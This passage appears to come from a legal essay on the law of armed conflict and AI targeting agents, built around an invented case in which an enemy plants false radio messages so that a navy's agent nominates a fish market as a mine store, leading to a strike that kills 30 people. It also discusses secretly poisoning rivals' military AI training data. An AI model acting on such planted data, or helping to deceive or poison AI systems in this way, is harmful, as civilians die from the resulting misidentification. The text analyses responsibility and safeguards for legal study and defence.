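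Naval law allows more disguise. A warship may traditionally fly a false flag until it attacks, although the San Remo Manual forbids it to pose as a hospital ship or a passenger ship at any time. A minelayer that only broadcasts a false position would normally be using a lawful ruse. Anyone building a targeting agent should therefore expect its data to include deception that the law permits.

Article 37 also requires that a ruse break no other rule of the law of war, which matters more when the false data could cause deaths.

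### A strike on a fish market

In an invented case, the enemy keeps its sea mines in a boat shed. It claims in radio messages, which it expects the navy to intercept, that the mines are in a fish market 600 metres away, and it mentions a delivery at 05:00. The agent sends a drone, which photographs lorries unloading crates at the market at that time, and then nominates the building as a target. An officer compares the photograph with the messages and, within a minute, approves a strike that kills 30 people.

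The coordinates were accurate for the market, and the drone was in the right place. Its picture of lorries unloading seemed to confirm the message, but lorries unload there every morning and would have done so whether or not the market held mines. The picture was therefore no evidence of how the building was used, which was the claim that mattered.

The messages were not perfidious, because they took protection away from the market instead of falsely claiming it. One legal view is that sending them was a permitted form of misinformation and that the duty to verify stays with the navy. The argument is that the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and the sender only transmitted words, while the navy chose to fire.

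A competing view, which the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposed in 2024, is that someone who interferes with an enemy's AI should take on an attacker's responsibilities when the resulting harm was foreseeable. If the enemy chose the market knowing that people worked there at 05:00, it used the navy's missile against civilians almost as if the missile were its own. The argument is weaker if the enemy named a building that it honestly believed was empty. It is also weaker here than for someone who takes over a missile in flight, because the navy still had to decide whether to fire.

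A deceiver might still accept some limits. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for secretly corrupting the data that rivals use to train military AI. Conti accepts that a resulting misidentification could cause destruction later, and wants planners to confine the effects to clearly military situations. Outside armed conflict, Conti treats this restraint as good policy, not a legal duty. The article concerns training data, but the same restraint would have ruled out naming a working market.

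Under Article 51 of the protocol, the enemy's conduct does not release the navy from its own duties. Whether the navy met them depends on what it could feasibly have checked. Pictures from earlier mornings would have shown the same lorries, and a public map might have labelled the market. If the navy had either and nobody looked, there is a strong case that it failed to verify the target. The protocol also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a place normally used by civilians is not in military use.

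A more lenient view is that a commander may reasonably rely on intelligence staff and on a system that has worked well, and that waiting for another morning's pictures might not have been feasible if the mines were about to go to sea. That defence is weaker if the commander knew that the agent accepted locations from enemy messages, or had set a pace that left one minute for each review.

Shereshevsky and a co-author suggest tightening the limits on civilian harm when AI helps select targets, for instance by presuming a strike unlawful above a fixed level of expected harm. Such a rule might not have prevented the strike on the market. With the building misidentified as a mine store, the estimate would have included few civilians, so the expected harm could have stayed below the limit.

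Criminal guilt requires more than a failed check. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in a case about attacks on civilians. An officer who honestly believed the message would probably escape conviction under the first standard, but might not under the second if the officer had ignored an obvious risk. The state may have to pay compensation for a breach by its forces even if no individual is guilty.

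Long before the strike, the people who fielded the system decided that an intercept could supply a target's location and that the approval screen need not show where the location came from. Article 57 covers those who plan or decide on an attack, a description that fits these people poorly. Article 36 requires states party to the protocol to review the legality of new weapons and new "means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether that includes software that only recommends targets. Some exclude it because a person still decides, while others include it because it shapes how the force chooses what to attack.

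A supplier may be unable to judge the risk alone. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. The military knows how it uses the model but may not know the model's weaknesses. Before officers rely on such a system, the supplier and the military would have to test it together on deceptive data, tell the officers which values an enemy can influence, and withdraw `nominate` if the reviewers approve false targets as readily as true ones.
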